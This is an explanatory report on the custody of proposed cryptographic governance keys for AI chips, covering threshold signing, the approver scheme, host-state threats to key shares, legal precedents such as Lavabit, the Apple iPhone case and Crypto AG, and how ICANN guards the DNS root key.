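# Where an international body would keep AI chip governance keys: sites, jurisdiction and legal immunity

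## What are AI chip governance keys, and why does their location matter?

An AI chip is a processor built to train and run AI models. Data centres hold them by the thousand, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones. A *governance key* is a private cryptographic key whose signature such chips require before they accept new rules, new firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls a chip) or permission to run. No state or international organization appears to hold one for AI chips at present. Researchers have proposed governance keys as a way for rival states to bind themselves to common limits on AI, and under some proposals several states, or an international body, would have some control over each signature.

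A key is a long number stored on a device. That device is kept in a country whose police can enter the building and whose courts can give orders to the people who work there. This country is called the *host state*. If one signature made with the key could switch off or reprogram a large part of the world's AI hardware, the host state's government would have a reason to want control of the device, and every other government would have a reason to worry about that. How serious the worry is depends a good deal on what the key can sign and what the chips do when they receive no signature.

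### How a chip checks a signature

Digital signatures use two keys that a computer generates as a pair. The private key produces signatures and stays secret. The public key can be shared with anyone, because it can only check whether the matching private key signed a given file. If even one character of the file changes, the check fails. As far as anyone knows, existing computers can't work out the private key from the public key if the signature scheme is well chosen.

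The manufacturer writes the public key into the chip's hardware at the factory, for example by burning microscopic fuses that nobody can restore. When new firmware arrives with a signature attached, the chip checks the signature against the stored public key before loading the file, and discards the file if the check fails. The holder of the private key does not need to be online at that moment or know that the chip exists.

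So whoever can get the private key to sign can change the behaviour of chips anywhere in the world without going near them. A chip cannot distinguish a signature produced through the agreed procedure from one that soldiers forced an engineer to produce. Here, *forging* means producing a valid signature that the agreed procedure did not authorize, which does not require breaking the cryptography. *Blocking* means preventing a signature that the procedure did authorize.

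Authority over firmware is the broadest kind, since firmware can contain rules about what the chip will compute. For example, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation must include particular safety features. An operating licence is narrower. It is a signed permit that has an expiry date and may cover only one named device. Without a valid licence, the chip will not run, or will not run the largest jobs.

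For proofs of a chip's state or location, the chip itself does the signing. It uses its own private key to sign a statement about itself, such as which firmware it has loaded. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* describes how this works for location (GeoComply sells location checks, so it has an interest in the method). A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs it and sends it back. The delay puts an upper limit on how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. These proofs often only report information, but somebody still has to vouch that the chip's key belongs to a genuine chip, and somebody has to decide which servers count as landmarks. Petrie and colleagues also describe chips that would stop working if they could not show that they were near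 a trusted landmark. In that design, whoever appoints the landmarks effectively holds a governance key.

### Devices that hold keys, and keys in pieces

Organizations with a valuable key usually keep it in a *hardware security module* (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores the key and signs files with it without revealing it. Banks use HSMs in their payment systems, and the companies that vouch for the identity of websites use them too. A well-made module erases the key if someone drills into the casing. HSMs protect well against copying, but much less well against someone who has the operators' passwords and smart cards, or who controls the operators themselves.

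The holders can divide a key into *key shares* to avoid trusting one device and its keepers. A set number of shares, the *threshold*, must be used together to produce a signature. With five shares and a threshold of three, a thief who steals two shares cannot sign anything, and the holders can still sign if two shares are lost. In current methods, each HSM computes a partial result from its own share, so the complete key never has to exist in one place. The partial results are combined into one ordinary signature, which the chip can check with a single public key.

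Another way to ensure that several parties agree is to give each a complete key and have the chip require a signature from every one. The chip must then store several public keys and count the signatures. Both methods can enforce the same voting rule, but they differ when the signatories change. Holders of key shares can redivide the same key among new holders without changing the chips, whereas separate keys tie the list of signatories to what the factory wrote into the hardware.

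### The approver scheme

The most detailed proposal for shared control, which uses separate keys, is Aarne and Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). They wrote it for ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research, as a companion to the overview by Petrie and colleagues. The proposed hardware would seal each AI chip and its memory inside a tamper-proof enclosure. A second chip in the enclosure, the *guarantee processor*, would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, where it could access and block anything passing in or out. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, the device would wipe its secrets and might also destroy the AI chip by blowing fuses on it.

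In the basic version of the scheme, a small set of *approvers*, probably major states or groups of states, control what the guarantee processors enforce. The factory sets the approvers' public keys in each guarantee processor during assembly. Every approver must sign new firmware, which carries any new rules. Each update specifies how long it remains valid, for example three months, and a clock on the device measures that time. When the update expires, the device locks down until its owner installs a newer version. To prevent one approver from forcing a lockdown by refusing to sign new firmware, some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, can sign an extension of the current version.

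Aarne and Petrie prefer unanimity for new rules because it makes the rules hard to abuse. Otherwise, a controlling majority could write a rule that slowed down the type of chip a rival used. They acknowledge that unanimity in effect lets the most risk-tolerant approver set the risk tolerance of the whole system, and that every added approver slows agreement on a fast-moving technology. They also consider ordinary voting, where a set number of votes out of the total would be enough, but doubt that major states would accept it without enough votes to block new rules, which would again give them a veto.

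The lifetimes are meant to ensure that everyone adopts the latest rules. They could be short at first, perhaps one month, so that the approvers could fix early bugs quickly, and longer once the firmware was stable.

Deciding how many approvers must sign an extension is difficult. If one signature were enough, an approver could agree with the others on a stricter ruleset, then secretly extend the old one and keep using it in some of its own data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer version existed. If an extension needed a majority, any two of three approvers could refuse to sign and make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie offer partial remedies. Chips could prove remotely which version they have loaded, although a state could claim that the chips in question had been lost in transit. Or each approver's private key could sit inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything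 it signs and will not sign two versions with conflicting dates. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of that second idea to further research.

### What happens when no signature comes

In a hypothetical scheme, an update expires on 1 April unless any two of three approvers, A, B and C, extend it. If the three fail to agree on new rules in March, A and B can sign an extension, and the chips keep running under the old rules. But if A and B both withhold their signatures, or someone has seized the devices that hold their keys, C cannot extend the update alone. Every chip under the scheme then locks down on 1 April, including those in A and B.

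If the designers had left out the expiry date, the same refusal would only have frozen the rules, and the chips would have kept running under the March version indefinitely. This difference matters a lot when choosing a site for a key. Forging a signature takes some skill or cooperation from the staff, but blocking one may take no more than cutting the power to a vault and posting a guard at the door. If chips stop by default without a new signature, a host state with no technical ability could do great harm within one update lifetime.

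Frozen rules can still do harm. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that secretly finds a way around the restrictions on a large number of chips, then withholds its signature from any repair so that only the other states remain bound. They point out that the stopping default allows a similar but worse trick, in which a state that has already freed its own chips refuses to sign anything and so disables everyone else's. Without forced updates, chip owners would also install only the updates that gave them more freedom, so in practice the rules could loosen but never tighten.

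A third option is for a chip to fall back on expiry to a permanent baseline ruleset that allows small-scale computing but forbids frontier research. Blocking renewal would then hurt AI developers without shutting down a hospital's diagnostic system. Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights, because no later signature could remove the uses it protects. They also think it would be very hard to build into early versions of the hardware, so the first governed chips would probably need one of the two cruder defaults, stopping or continuing to run.

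The risks of operating licences depend on whose signature a chip accepts. If a chip needs a licence from one particular government, that government can disable it by refusing. Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting a licence from any one of several major states, so that disabling a chip would require all of them to refuse. But a thief with just one key, or a host country that obtained one by coercion, could then license any chip.

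If chips shut down by default when a signature is missing, a host state could stop them by blocking access to the keys, even if every party to the agreement still wanted them to run. Some people might nonetheless welcome that default. Aarne and Petrie mention the argument that frontier AI development affects everyone and should go ahead only with the continuing consent of all the major parties. That position is coherent, but it assumes that a signature is missing only when a party has withheld consent.

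### Who holds the keys in late 2026

Manufacturers currently hold the nearest thing to governance keys for the world's AI chips, the keys that sign firmware updates. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update to add location checks to existing chips. No one else could issue that update. Nvidia does not appear to publish where it keeps its signing keys, but it is a private company headquartered in Santa Clara, California, and American courts and agencies can give it orders.

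Only some of the hardware for anything more ambitious exists. Current chips can encrypt their work and prove certain facts about their own configuration, which is useful to customers who do not trust their cloud provider. In 2025, Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version of their full design was feasible, but conceded that early versions might have to compromise on security. Aarne and Petrie were blunter about adapting commercial products, whose designers work in a hurry and do not plan for attacks by a determined state. The keys inside the chips are a known weak point. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access might extract them, and propose recognizing each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their method correctly re-identified up to 100% of chips, though only in small-scale tests. A smuggler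 who extracted a chip's own key could fake that chip's location but could not sign new firmware, because that requires a different key, which is kept elsewhere.

Location checks are the part already on the market. In 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips. It uses server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" outside the United States, the newer companies that rent out GPU capacity. The records would support audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department. The tool then covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect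 American technology’*, reports that Bloomberg saw the announcement as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia describes Fleet Intelligence as a way to verify chips, which is different from a way to disable them.

Congress has been moving in the same direction. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require "chip security mechanisms" in advanced AI chips before export, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, which *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes at length. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism that could reveal illegal diversion. The department could choose among several kinds of mechanism, including periodic on-site audits, so a chip could comply without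 any new cryptography.

The chip industry's trade association called the Chip Security Act's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has since said that people at Nvidia privately told him the mandates were feasible, in words like "yeah, of course we can do this", but never in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) attributes this account to MIT Technology Review and lists the Act among three chip-security bills under consideration for the annual defence bill. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach three export-control bills to that package. The main one would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China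 for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act may well be another, but Congress had not yet voted on the package.

Even if it passes, the Act would not create a governance key in the full sense. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by its supporters, quotes a clause under which nothing in the bill requires a kill switch or a geofence (a lock that disables a chip outside a permitted area). The clause may come from an earlier draft than the March 2026 text, but it shows that the bill's backers wanted to require a way to locate chips without requiring a way to disable them.

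Custody has already come up as an issue on a small scale. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from a Georgetown University research centre, concluded that signal-delay checks backed by physical inspections were the most workable method, but that they had significant shortcomings that had received too little attention. It recommended that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. That might satisfy an American regulator who does not quite trust an American manufacturer, but it seems unlikely to satisfy the Chinese government.

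### Why a foreign key is a security problem

At the end of July 2025, China's cyberspace regulator called Nvidia to a meeting about the H20, a chip that Nvidia had made less powerful to comply with American export rules and sell in China. The regulator spoke of "serious security issues". According to a news report quoted in security expert Bruce Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), it said that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips contained kill switches or backdoors.

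This is weak evidence about the H20, because the regulator attributed the claim to unnamed foreign experts and not to any examination of its own. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* suggests that the American bill had contributed to the suspicion, and notes that location checks by signal delay need neither a kill switch nor a backdoor. But the episode is good evidence about how states behave. China's government treated the mere possibility of a remote shutdown under foreign control as a matter of national security, at a time when no law required such a function and the manufacturer denied having built one. A governance key would make the function real and public. Any state that bought the chips would want to know who could use the key, and a promise from the holder would do little to reassure it.

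The approver scheme meets this concern by letting each major power keep its own key. The American and Chinese keys, for example, would each stay under their own country's law, so neither state would need a treaty to protect its vault from the local police. New rules need every approver's signature, so seizing another approver's key would not be enough to impose them. The main remaining danger is that approvers can refuse to sign whenever it suits them.

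That works for a handful of powerful states, but less well for the others, who would have to live under rules they could not veto. Aarne and Petrie propose that the smaller states might act together as a single approver. But a group of thirty or forty countries has no shared territory on which to keep a key, so one of them would have to host it, or several would have to host shares of it. The hosting problem grows if the parties transfer all signing from national governments to a *custodian body*, an international organization that would hold the key shares at its own sites. Its officers would sign when the agreed procedure required it. A single government could no longer block a signature just by keeping its official at home. However, every site would be on some state's territory, and that state would have physical access to a device it did not own.

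Aarne and Petrie expect some kind of international body that would set standards for the hardware, oversee the factories and keep a register of plants and data centres. They also imagine manufacturing machines that could switch to a different chip design only if the body's representative authorized it, which would presumably require a key as well. But in their appendix on how rules get signed, the keys belong to the approvers, and they name no building, city or country for any of them. The suggestion that an approver's key might sit inside a guarantee processor doesn't specify where that processor would be.

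No other published proposal appears to name a site, a host state or a legal status for key shares in international custody. Any judgement about how safe the shares would be must therefore rely on analogy with the keys, archives, premises and stored assets that states have already entrusted to international bodies.

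## What could a state do with a key share held on its territory?

Suppose a custodian body keeps the five shares of a governance key in hardware security modules in five different countries, and any three shares can sign. A host state that turns against the arrangement can reach only one share, which is too few to forge or block a signature. But its actions there may bring it one share closer to doing either, and its allies may host some of the other shares.

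The host state could take the device, extract the share from it, compel the operators to sign, keep the staff out, cut the power or communications, or secretly copy or weaken the equipment. An agreement with the custodian body might make most of these acts illegal, but the state's police and soldiers could still physically carry them out.

### Taking the device and extracting the share

A state could seize a key share with little preparation. Police would enter the building, unplug the module and take it away. The custodian body could then no longer sign with that share, so a seizure always helps a state to block signatures. The body would notice almost at once, because the module would stop responding.

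A key share helps a state forge a signature only if the state can make the hardware security module (HSM) holding the share sign, or can extract the share from it. The main standard for how well an HSM must resist such attacks is FIPS 140, a four-level standard that the US and Canadian governments use for security products. *Physical Security*, a paper from the chipmaker AMD, describes the top two levels. A Level 3 module must immediately erase its unprotected secrets when it detects someone probing through an opening. A Level 4 module must detect and respond to tampering across its entire enclosure, and must also have defences against deliberately induced faults and against being run outside its normal operating conditions.

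One Level 4 product is the 4770, a card that fits inside a server. In the card's security policy, IBM (2023) describes it as retaining secrets "despite foreseeable physical or logical attacks". NIST, the US standards agency, certified the card under an older version of the standard, so its *Certificate #4558* reached its end date on 21 September 2026. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, organizations can keep using such modules in existing systems. But a custodian body that wanted current certificates would have to replace its modules from time to time, and someone could tamper with a module during each delivery. The newer version takes its requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, which might make certification easier for China or Russia to accept if laboratories they trusted did the testing.

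A certified module has passed a laboratory's tests, but a well-funded state with the module in its possession and plenty of time might still defeat its protections.

Many HSMs also allow their owner to require several operators' credentials before the module will sign. These are typically smart cards with PINs, and the rule might be any three cards out of seven. This quorum of people activates a single module and is separate from the threshold of shares, which determines how many modules must take part in a signature. The quorum is optional, so the custodian body would have to insist on it. If fewer than three cardholders were at the site except on signing days, soldiers who stormed the building on any other day could not make the module sign. However, the quorum would also let a state block the share without touching the module, by keeping five of the seven cardholders away.

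If the equipment is good and signing requires a quorum, a state that seizes a module may still fail to extract its key share. The share would then be lost, but the other four sites could keep signing and the state would be no closer to forging a signature. If the state did extract the share, it could wait months or years for a chance to get two more. The custodian body would have to assume that this had happened, because in both cases it would see only that the module had stopped responding.

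A state that wants to forge signatures gains more from extracting the key share than from seizing the module, because with a copy of the share it no longer needs the module or the cardholders. Extraction doesn't by itself block signing. If the state copied the share covertly and left the module working, the custodian body could keep signing with the original and might never learn of the copy. A failed attempt would be easier to spot, because the module should erase the share and stop working.

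### Keeping staff out and cutting the lines

A state that only wants to block the use of a key share can post guards at the entrance, cancel the operators' passes or declare a security alert in the street. None of these measures helps it forge signatures. How quickly they work depends on the signing procedure. If operators must insert their cards in person, the share is out of use the same day. If they can activate the module from abroad, it might keep signing until it needs a repair. Remote activation is also dangerous, so a cautious custodian body would probably require operators to be present, which would make blocking access to the site more effective.

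A state could disrupt both kinds of procedure by cutting the site's electricity or data connection, although generators can delay the effect and operators could perhaps carry files in and out by hand. The custodian body would know immediately that the site was offline, but it might not know why. Power grids fail and excavators cut cables by accident, so the host government could deny responsibility for days, which might be enough if an update was about to expire.

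Unlike a raid, these acts are also easy to reverse. A government can restore power once it receives a concession, and the share will usually still be there. But when mains power is off, modules of this type generally rely on a battery to detect intruders (one of the two circuit boards in IBM's 4770 serves as a battery holder). They tend to erase their secrets if the battery runs down. If nobody could get in to replace it, a temporary block could permanently destroy the share, perhaps without the host state intending it.

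### Compelling the operators to sign

A state could use a court order or a threat to make enough operators present their credentials, and the module would then sign as usual. That would give the state one share's contribution to a forged signature without damaging anything. To block a signature instead, it could order the same operators not to sign. The custodian body might not find out, especially if the operators live locally and the state can forbid them to talk. Automatic records of every use would help, as long as they reached the other sites before anyone could alter them.

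The closest precedents involve American companies, which had no international immunity to rely on. Lavabit was a small email provider run by Ladar Levison, with around 400,000 users. In June 2013 a federal magistrate judge ordered it to help the FBI collect metadata, such as the senders, recipients and times of emails, on one customer under criminal investigation. The order relied on the Pen/Trap Statute, which obliges companies to give "technical assistance" with devices that record who is contacting whom. The appeal court's opinion, *In re: Under Seal* (Agee, 2014), recounts what followed.

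Much of Lavabit's traffic was unreadable without its private encryption keys. On 16 July the government obtained a warrant that expressly covered those keys, under a second law, the Stored Communications Act. Levison objected that the keys would expose every customer, because all of Lavabit's customers shared only five pairs. He had offered to collect the target's data himself for $2,000, but the government wanted it in real time and had no way to check what he supplied. On 1 August the district court ordered him to hand over the keys. The judge accepted that the government would not collect other customers' data, even though the keys would let it do so.

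Levison first supplied a mostly illegible 11-page printout in 4-point type. The court then imposed a fine of $5,000 a day. He provided the keys two days later, nearly six weeks after the first order, and shut the company down. The appeal court upheld the contempt ruling in April 2014 because Lavabit had not raised its main legal arguments in the lower court, so it never decided whether either law covers encryption keys. The case is therefore better evidence of what a government can get in practice than of what American law allows.

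Levison's keys were files that he could print. If they had been held in an HSM that blocks export, he could not have handed them over, but a government can ask for a signature instead. The FBI did this in 2016, when it wanted to search the work iPhone of Syed Rizwan Farook, one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Like the proposed governed chips, iPhones run only signed software, and Apple holds the signing key.

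In *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (16 February 2016), Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym of the US District Court for the Central District of California told Apple to help the FBI guess a phone's passcode. The order required Apple to disable the function that might erase the phone after wrong guesses, let the FBI enter guesses electronically, and remove the delays between them. Pym suggested a signed software file that would run only on that phone. She relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders necessary for exercising their jurisdiction.

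Apple objected. The US Department of Justice's *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016) called the order "modest" and pointed out that, by Apple's own estimate, the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. It also argued, correctly, that signing one file would not give anybody Apple's signing key. That would do little to reassure a custodian body. A host state could likewise ask for a single operating licence, or for one rule that applied only to chips in its own data centres, and truthfully say that the key would never leave the vault, but the signature would still be forged.

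In a footnote to the same filing, the department said the FBI could not modify the phone's software itself without Apple's source code and "private electronic signature", which it described elsewhere in the filing as "the keys to the kingdom". The department had not demanded these because it thought Apple would like that even less. It suggested that if Apple preferred to hand them over, its programmers would have less work to do, and cited the Lavabit ruling in support.

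The courts never settled the matter. On 29 February, a magistrate judge in New York had refused a similar request about another iPhone, holding that the All Writs Act did not authorize it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc*. The government appealed, but then somebody gave it the passcode. In California, the FBI got into Farook's phone without Apple, according to the US Department of Justice's *Government's Status Report* of 28 March 2016. An unnamed third party helped, according to the German broadcaster DW. The court then canceled its order at the government's request, according to TechRadar's *It's over*.

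Apple never had to sign the file, but a court in a country with strong legal protections had ordered it to write and sign software against its will, and Apple had to fight the order in public. An operator in a country with weaker courts might not get a hearing.

### Secretly copying or weakening the equipment

A host state could also alter the module that holds the share. Unlike an order to sign, this might go unnoticed by everyone at the site. The state could tamper with the module on its way to the vault or during a repair, or through an arrangement with the manufacturer. An alteration that revealed the share would help the state forge signatures, while the module would seem to work normally. The alteration could also include a hidden way to disable the module, although a state that can cut the power has little need for one.

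The best-documented case of this kind is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that made cipher machines for governments. From the early 1950s, its founder, Boris Hagelin, had a "handshake deal" that let American intelligence decide which customers got breakable machines, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company for $5.75 million in 1970. They each held half until the CIA became the sole owner in 1994, according to the Crypto Museum, which contributed to the reporting that exposed the operation in 2020. DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* puts the number of countries that bought the machines at more than 120. The company had already been liquidated in 2018, according to Swissinfo.

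Neither agency needed a court order, because they owned the company and could decide what it built. The customers installed the machines themselves, in their own guarded buildings. The analogy with a governance key is imperfect, because these machines protected messages rather than signing anything. But a government that can sell weak cipher machines for decades could presumably sell weak HSMs too.

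The Swiss authorities' role in this is more relevant to a host state. GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of the parliamentary committee that oversees Swiss intelligence, found that the Swiss foreign intelligence service had known about the foreign ownership and the weak machines since autumn 1993. The service kept quiet and collected technical details so that it could break the encryption too, later with American consent. The committee concluded that this was lawful. Swiss law, now Article 34(2) of the Intelligence Service Act, allows the service to use a Swiss company jointly with a foreign agency to gather information about other countries. The committee objected, however, that no defence minister before the one in office at the time of the report had been told.

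According to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), an English summary of the findings, only the head of the Swiss intelligence service and at most two other employees knew the secret at any one time. Swiss federal police investigated the company in 1994 and 1995 and gave up without establishing who owned it, even though another part of the same government knew. A custodian body should therefore be careful about relying on a host government's assurances, since the minister who gives them may be sincere but unaware of what another part of the government knows.

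After the exposure, the Swiss economic affairs secretariat filed a criminal complaint about possible breaches of export rules, and in June 2020 the government authorized a prosecution. The GPDel thought the secretariat had handled the facts carelessly and reasoned poorly about the law, and that it had filed the complaint to pass a political problem to the courts.

Inspection offers some protection. The GPDel believed that Crypto AG had never supplied weak machines to the Swiss authorities, and considered it important that they could examine the machines and even influence the design. It added that this was possible only with suppliers who developed and built their equipment in Switzerland. An international body has no industry of its own, so it would need the right to examine designs and take sample modules apart, and experts from rival states to do it. Inspection might still fail. The English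 summary also says that a second Swiss manufacturer, which Swiss broadcaster SRF later identified as Omnisec, sold insecure equipment to the Swiss federal government. The defence ministry closed the security gap only after it came to light sometime between 2002 and 2008.

The table below covers a single share, so "yes" means that the act brings the host state one share closer to forging or blocking.

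| Act | Helps to forge? | Helps to block? | Would the custodian body notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the device | Only if the state can then activate it or extract the share | Yes | Yes, almost at once |
| Extracting the share | Yes | Not by itself, but a failed attempt may erase the share | Yes if the module disappears or erases the share; perhaps not if the state succeeds covertly |
| Compelling operators to sign | Yes, while the state controls enough operators | Yes, if the state orders them not to sign | Only if somebody reports it or records of use reach other sites |
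| Denying staff access | No | Yes, as soon as the module needs someone on site | Yes, at once |
| Cutting power or communications | No | Yes | Yes, at once, though the cause may be unclear |
| Secretly copying or weakening the equipment | Yes | Possibly, through a hidden way to disable the module | Probably not, perhaps for decades |

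## Where do existing international keys sit, and under whose law?

The best-documented key that the whole world relies on protects the Internet's domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into the numeric addresses computers use to find each other. Software around the world stores the public half of this key and rejects records that don't trace back to a signature from the private half, much as a governed chip would reject unsigned firmware. People from many countries help operate the key, but every device that holds the private half is in the United States. The organization responsible for it is a California nonprofit with no immunity from American courts.

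### What the root key signs

The root zone is the file at the top of the DNS that lists the servers responsible for each top-level domain, such as .org or .br. Verisign, an American company, signs this file with its own key. A second key, the root key signing key (the *root key*), certifies Verisign's public key by signing it. Resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, need only the public half of the root key to check the whole chain of signatures.

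The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates the Domain Name System (DNS). Its affiliate Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) holds the root key using ICANN's property and staff, according to ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025). Nobody who helps control the root key may also help control Verisign's key. This rule protects against dishonest insiders more than against the US government, because American courts can give orders to both PTI and Verisign.

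PTI uses the root key to sign Verisign's keys, under the name of the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), each signature may be valid for at most 21 days and must normally expire within 180 days of the signing. PTI therefore makes a few months' supply of signatures at a time, at a recorded meeting called a key ceremony. IANA's *DNSSEC Information* page listed the 63rd ceremony for 12 November 2026, to sign Verisign's keys for the first quarter of 2027.

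If the ceremonies stopped, the supply of signatures would normally run out within six months, and resolvers that check them would start to reject the root zone. Some designers want AI chips to stop working in a similar way if their authorization isn't renewed. The DNS safeguard is weaker because a resolver's operator can turn off the checking, which the owner of a governed chip could not do.

### Two buildings in one country

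PTI keeps the root key in two facilities, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. Each has spare equipment and a complete copy of the key, so either can do all the signing if the other is destroyed.

Each building holds the whole key rather than a share of it. Someone who took full control of one building could therefore forge signatures, but could not prevent signing while the other building kept working. The US government could do both, since both buildings are on its territory.

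To reach a module, people have to pass through a series of locked tiers, each of which requires two-factor authentication. ICANN logs and films every entry. The innermost tiers also require particular combinations of people:

| Task | Who must take part |
|---|---|
| Enter the safe room | 1 ceremony administrator and 1 internal witness |
| Reach the modules and the cards that activate them | Also 1 of 2 safe controllers from a first pair and 1 of 2 from a second pair |
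| Activate a module | Also 3 of 7 crypto officers |
| Reach the encrypted backups of the root key | 1 ceremony administrator, 1 internal witness and 1 of the first pair of safe controllers |
| Rebuild the key that encrypts the backups | 5 of 7 recovery key share holders (for one type of backup key, crypto officers can also supply the shares) |

Using the root key therefore takes at least seven people in four roles, and nobody may hold two roles. The administrators, witnesses and safe controllers work for ICANN or PTI. The *crypto officers* and *recovery key share holders* are outside volunteers, and each facility has its own seven crypto officers.

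At a ceremony, the administrator and the witness let the group into the safe room, and the controllers open the safes. Three or more officers unlock deposit boxes and take out smart cards, which go into the module one at a time. A quorum of officers must stay while the module is active. PTI checks that the public keys it has received come from Verisign, signs them and shuts the module down. It then publishes the script, audit logs and photographs.

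ICANN chose the numbers so that the chance of finding a full set of colluders is below one in a million if 5% of the trusted people are dishonest. On that assumption, the chance that at least three of the seven officers are dishonest is about 0.4%, and they would still need a dishonest person in each of the staff positions. But the calculation treats each person's dishonesty as independent of everyone else's. That might be roughly right when a criminal is offering bribes, but it is wrong for a host state, which could put every employee under the same court order at once.

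### How much the foreign volunteers can prevent

IANA requires the crypto officers and recovery key share holders to come from separate organizations with no ties to PTI, ICANN or Verisign. ICANN chose the first seven share holders in 2010, and they came from Britain, Burkina Faso, Canada, China, the Czech Republic, Trinidad and Tobago, and the United States. Despite this mix of nationalities, the details of the procedure suggest that the American government could use the key without help from foreigners.

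A crypto officer takes home only the metal key to a deposit box. The smart card stays in the box, inside the facility, because IANA requires everything needed to activate the modules to be on site. IANA also sets the same PIN, 11223344, for every card and publishes it in the policy. A government that controlled the building could presumably drill the boxes open, insert three cards and sign whatever it liked with no officer present. Keeping the cards off site, as in the previous section's example, would prevent this.

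The government might also try to extract the key from a module. IANA accepts modules certified at Level 4 of the older version of the FIPS 140 standard or Level 3 of the newer one. The modules PTI is introducing as it replaces the root key between 2024 and 2027 may therefore be certified to a lower level of protection than the old ones.

The recovery key share holders do keep some key material outside American territory. Each has a smart card with one share of the key that encrypts the backups. IANA's archived *Launch FAQ* recommends storing it in a safe deposit box at the holder's local bank. Once a year the holders prove that they still have their shares, typically by sending a picture of the share together with a secret phrase from ICANN. But the shares are useless without an encrypted backup, and IANA forbids removing any copy of the working root key from the secure facilities in any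 form. If the US government closed both buildings, all seven holders together could not restore the key in another country.

The volunteers are more useful as witnesses. PTI would struggle to misuse the key during a ceremony without one of them noticing, and that person could say so publicly after flying home to Brazil or Sweden. This makes secret misuse harder but would not stop an open seizure.

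### ICANN's legal status

ICANN used to manage the root key under a contract with the US Department of Commerce. ICANN's *Consultation on Root Zone KSK Rollover* cites that contract as the source of the organization's duty to generate the key, look after it and sign with it. The department gave up its oversight of these functions in 2016, but ICANN remained a California nonprofit public-benefit corporation. It has never received the immunities that a US statute lets the president grant to certain international organizations.

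Private plaintiffs had already tried to take advantage of this. In 2014, victims of terrorism who had won American judgments against Iran, Syria and North Korea asked a federal court to make ICANN hand over those countries' top-level domains, such as .ir. The plaintiffs lost on appeal in 2016, mainly because a transfer would have harmed third parties who depended on the domains and the wider system. The appeal court assumed, without deciding, that a top-level domain was property it could seize. The case concerned entries in the root zone, not the root key, but nobody doubted that an American court could give ICANN orders.

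An ICANN working group debated jurisdiction in 2017 and 2018, and one practical complaint was about US sanctions. An American organization generally needs a licence from the Treasury Department to do business with people in a sanctioned country, but under ICANN's standard terms for registrars (the companies that sell domain names), ICANN had no obligation to apply for one. The group recommended that ICANN promise to use its best efforts to get such licences and look into a general licence covering ordinary DNS business.

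Some participants wanted ICANN to seek partial immunity. This would have stopped American courts and agencies from interfering with its management of the DNS, while California law would still have governed how ICANN ran itself. Opponents feared that immunity would make ICANN less accountable. The 2016 reforms had just given Internet users, companies and governments new ways to enforce ICANN's bylaws, and these ultimately relied on the California courts.

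The group didn't recommend immunity. Brazil's government dissented, arguing that the report failed to deal with the central problem of one country having authority over a body that serves the whole world. The final report recorded the disagreement and suggested that people who shared Brazil's concerns continue the discussion in another forum.

A custodian body for governance keys would face the same dilemma. A national court that can order it to follow its own rules can probably also order it to break them. Partial immunity is meant to keep the first power and remove the second, but someone would have to decide which kind of order a given case involved. If a judge in the host state decides, the protection depends on that judge's independence.

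### The 2025 requests to move a module abroad

ICANN reviews PTI's performance every few years, and in spring 2025 it invited comments on a draft of the second review. George Michaelson, a crypto officer at the Culpeper facility who works for the Asia-Pacific region's Internet address registry, responded in a private capacity. In *A response to “Second IANA Naming Function Review Team (IFR2) Initial Report”* (Michaelson, 2025), he asked for a formal public review of whether to operate a module outside the continental United States.

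Michaelson praised the staff. He argued mainly that an organization that acts for the whole world should be seen to include the rest of the world in more than its volunteer roles. He recalled that when he raised the matter about 15 years earlier, people told him privately that ICANN had considered a foreign site but did not think it expedient. There had been no substantive public discussion then, and nobody had created a way to reopen the decision.

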